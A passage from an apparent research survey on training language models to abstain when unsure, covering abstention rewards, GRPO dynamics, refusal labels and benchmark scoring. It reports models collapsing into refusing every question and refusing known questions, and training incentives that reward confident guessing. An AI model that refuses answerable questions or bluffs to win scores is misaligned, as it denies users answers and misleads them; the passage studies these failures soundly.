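Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and abstaining earns $r$. Answering is then worthwhile when the chance of being right exceeds $(1+r)/2$. This threshold is 50% when $r = 0$, and raising $r$ makes the model abstain more often. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

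However, training may not settle at this threshold. *KARL* (2026) shows that a fixed three-level reward can lead the model to abstain on every question. The cause is GRPO, a common training method that samples a group of responses to the same question and rewards each one relative to the group. Suppose three responses are wrong and earn −1 each, while a fourth abstains and earns 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which gives the abstention an advantage of about 1.7. The advantage would be the same if abstaining had earned −0.9, because the division removes the size of the difference.

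Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which pushes the model strongly toward abstaining. Once over-refusal becomes so extreme that the model abstains every time, all the responses in a group earn the same reward and learning stops.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining to each question, using the group of responses to gauge the model's confidence. In tests on AbstentionBench, the method kept the original accuracy and beat a fixed three-level reward on 17 of 31 datasets. Its advantage over the fixed reward therefore seems modest.

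### Where the analogy fails

Whether a trivia question is an outlier depends on the model, whereas a picture of a mountain is outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes for every classifier. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on refusal labels made for Mistral 7B, the share of known questions it refused rose from 43% to 61%. Labels made for Baichuan2 7B raised the share to 81%. Part of the increase came from the larger number of refusals in these training sets, but many of the labels were also wrong for Llama.

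The right labels also change as the model learns. If later training teaches it a fact, a refusal that was justified becomes an over-refusal. R-Tuning might cause this itself, because it trains the model on the correct answers to the questions it marks as unsure.

A question can also look familiar even when the model doesn't know the answer. "Who wrote this novel?" has the same form for a famous book and an obscure one. Zhang and colleagues measured the perplexity of their training questions, which is low when the text is predictable to the model. In one factual dataset, LLaMA 13B had an average perplexity of 43 on questions it answered correctly and 49 on those it got wrong. In two of 15 comparisons across models and datasets, the questions the model got wrong were more predictable than those it got right. A detector that looks for unusual text would therefore miss many questions the model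 can't answer. The closest equivalent in images is near-OOD data, where general outliers often helped least.

Finally, standard OE always rewards low confidence on outliers, but language models often go through further training and tests that reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is why hallucinations persist. On a four-option test that gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, a random guess scores 0.25 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. They propose changing how the dominant benchmarks are scored, because adding separate hallucination tests would leave the incentive to guess in place.

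Kirichenko and colleagues found a related effect in Tülu 3, a series of models released at several stages of training. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, made the model abstain less. Later training can therefore make a model guess again after an earlier stage taught it to say "I don't know."
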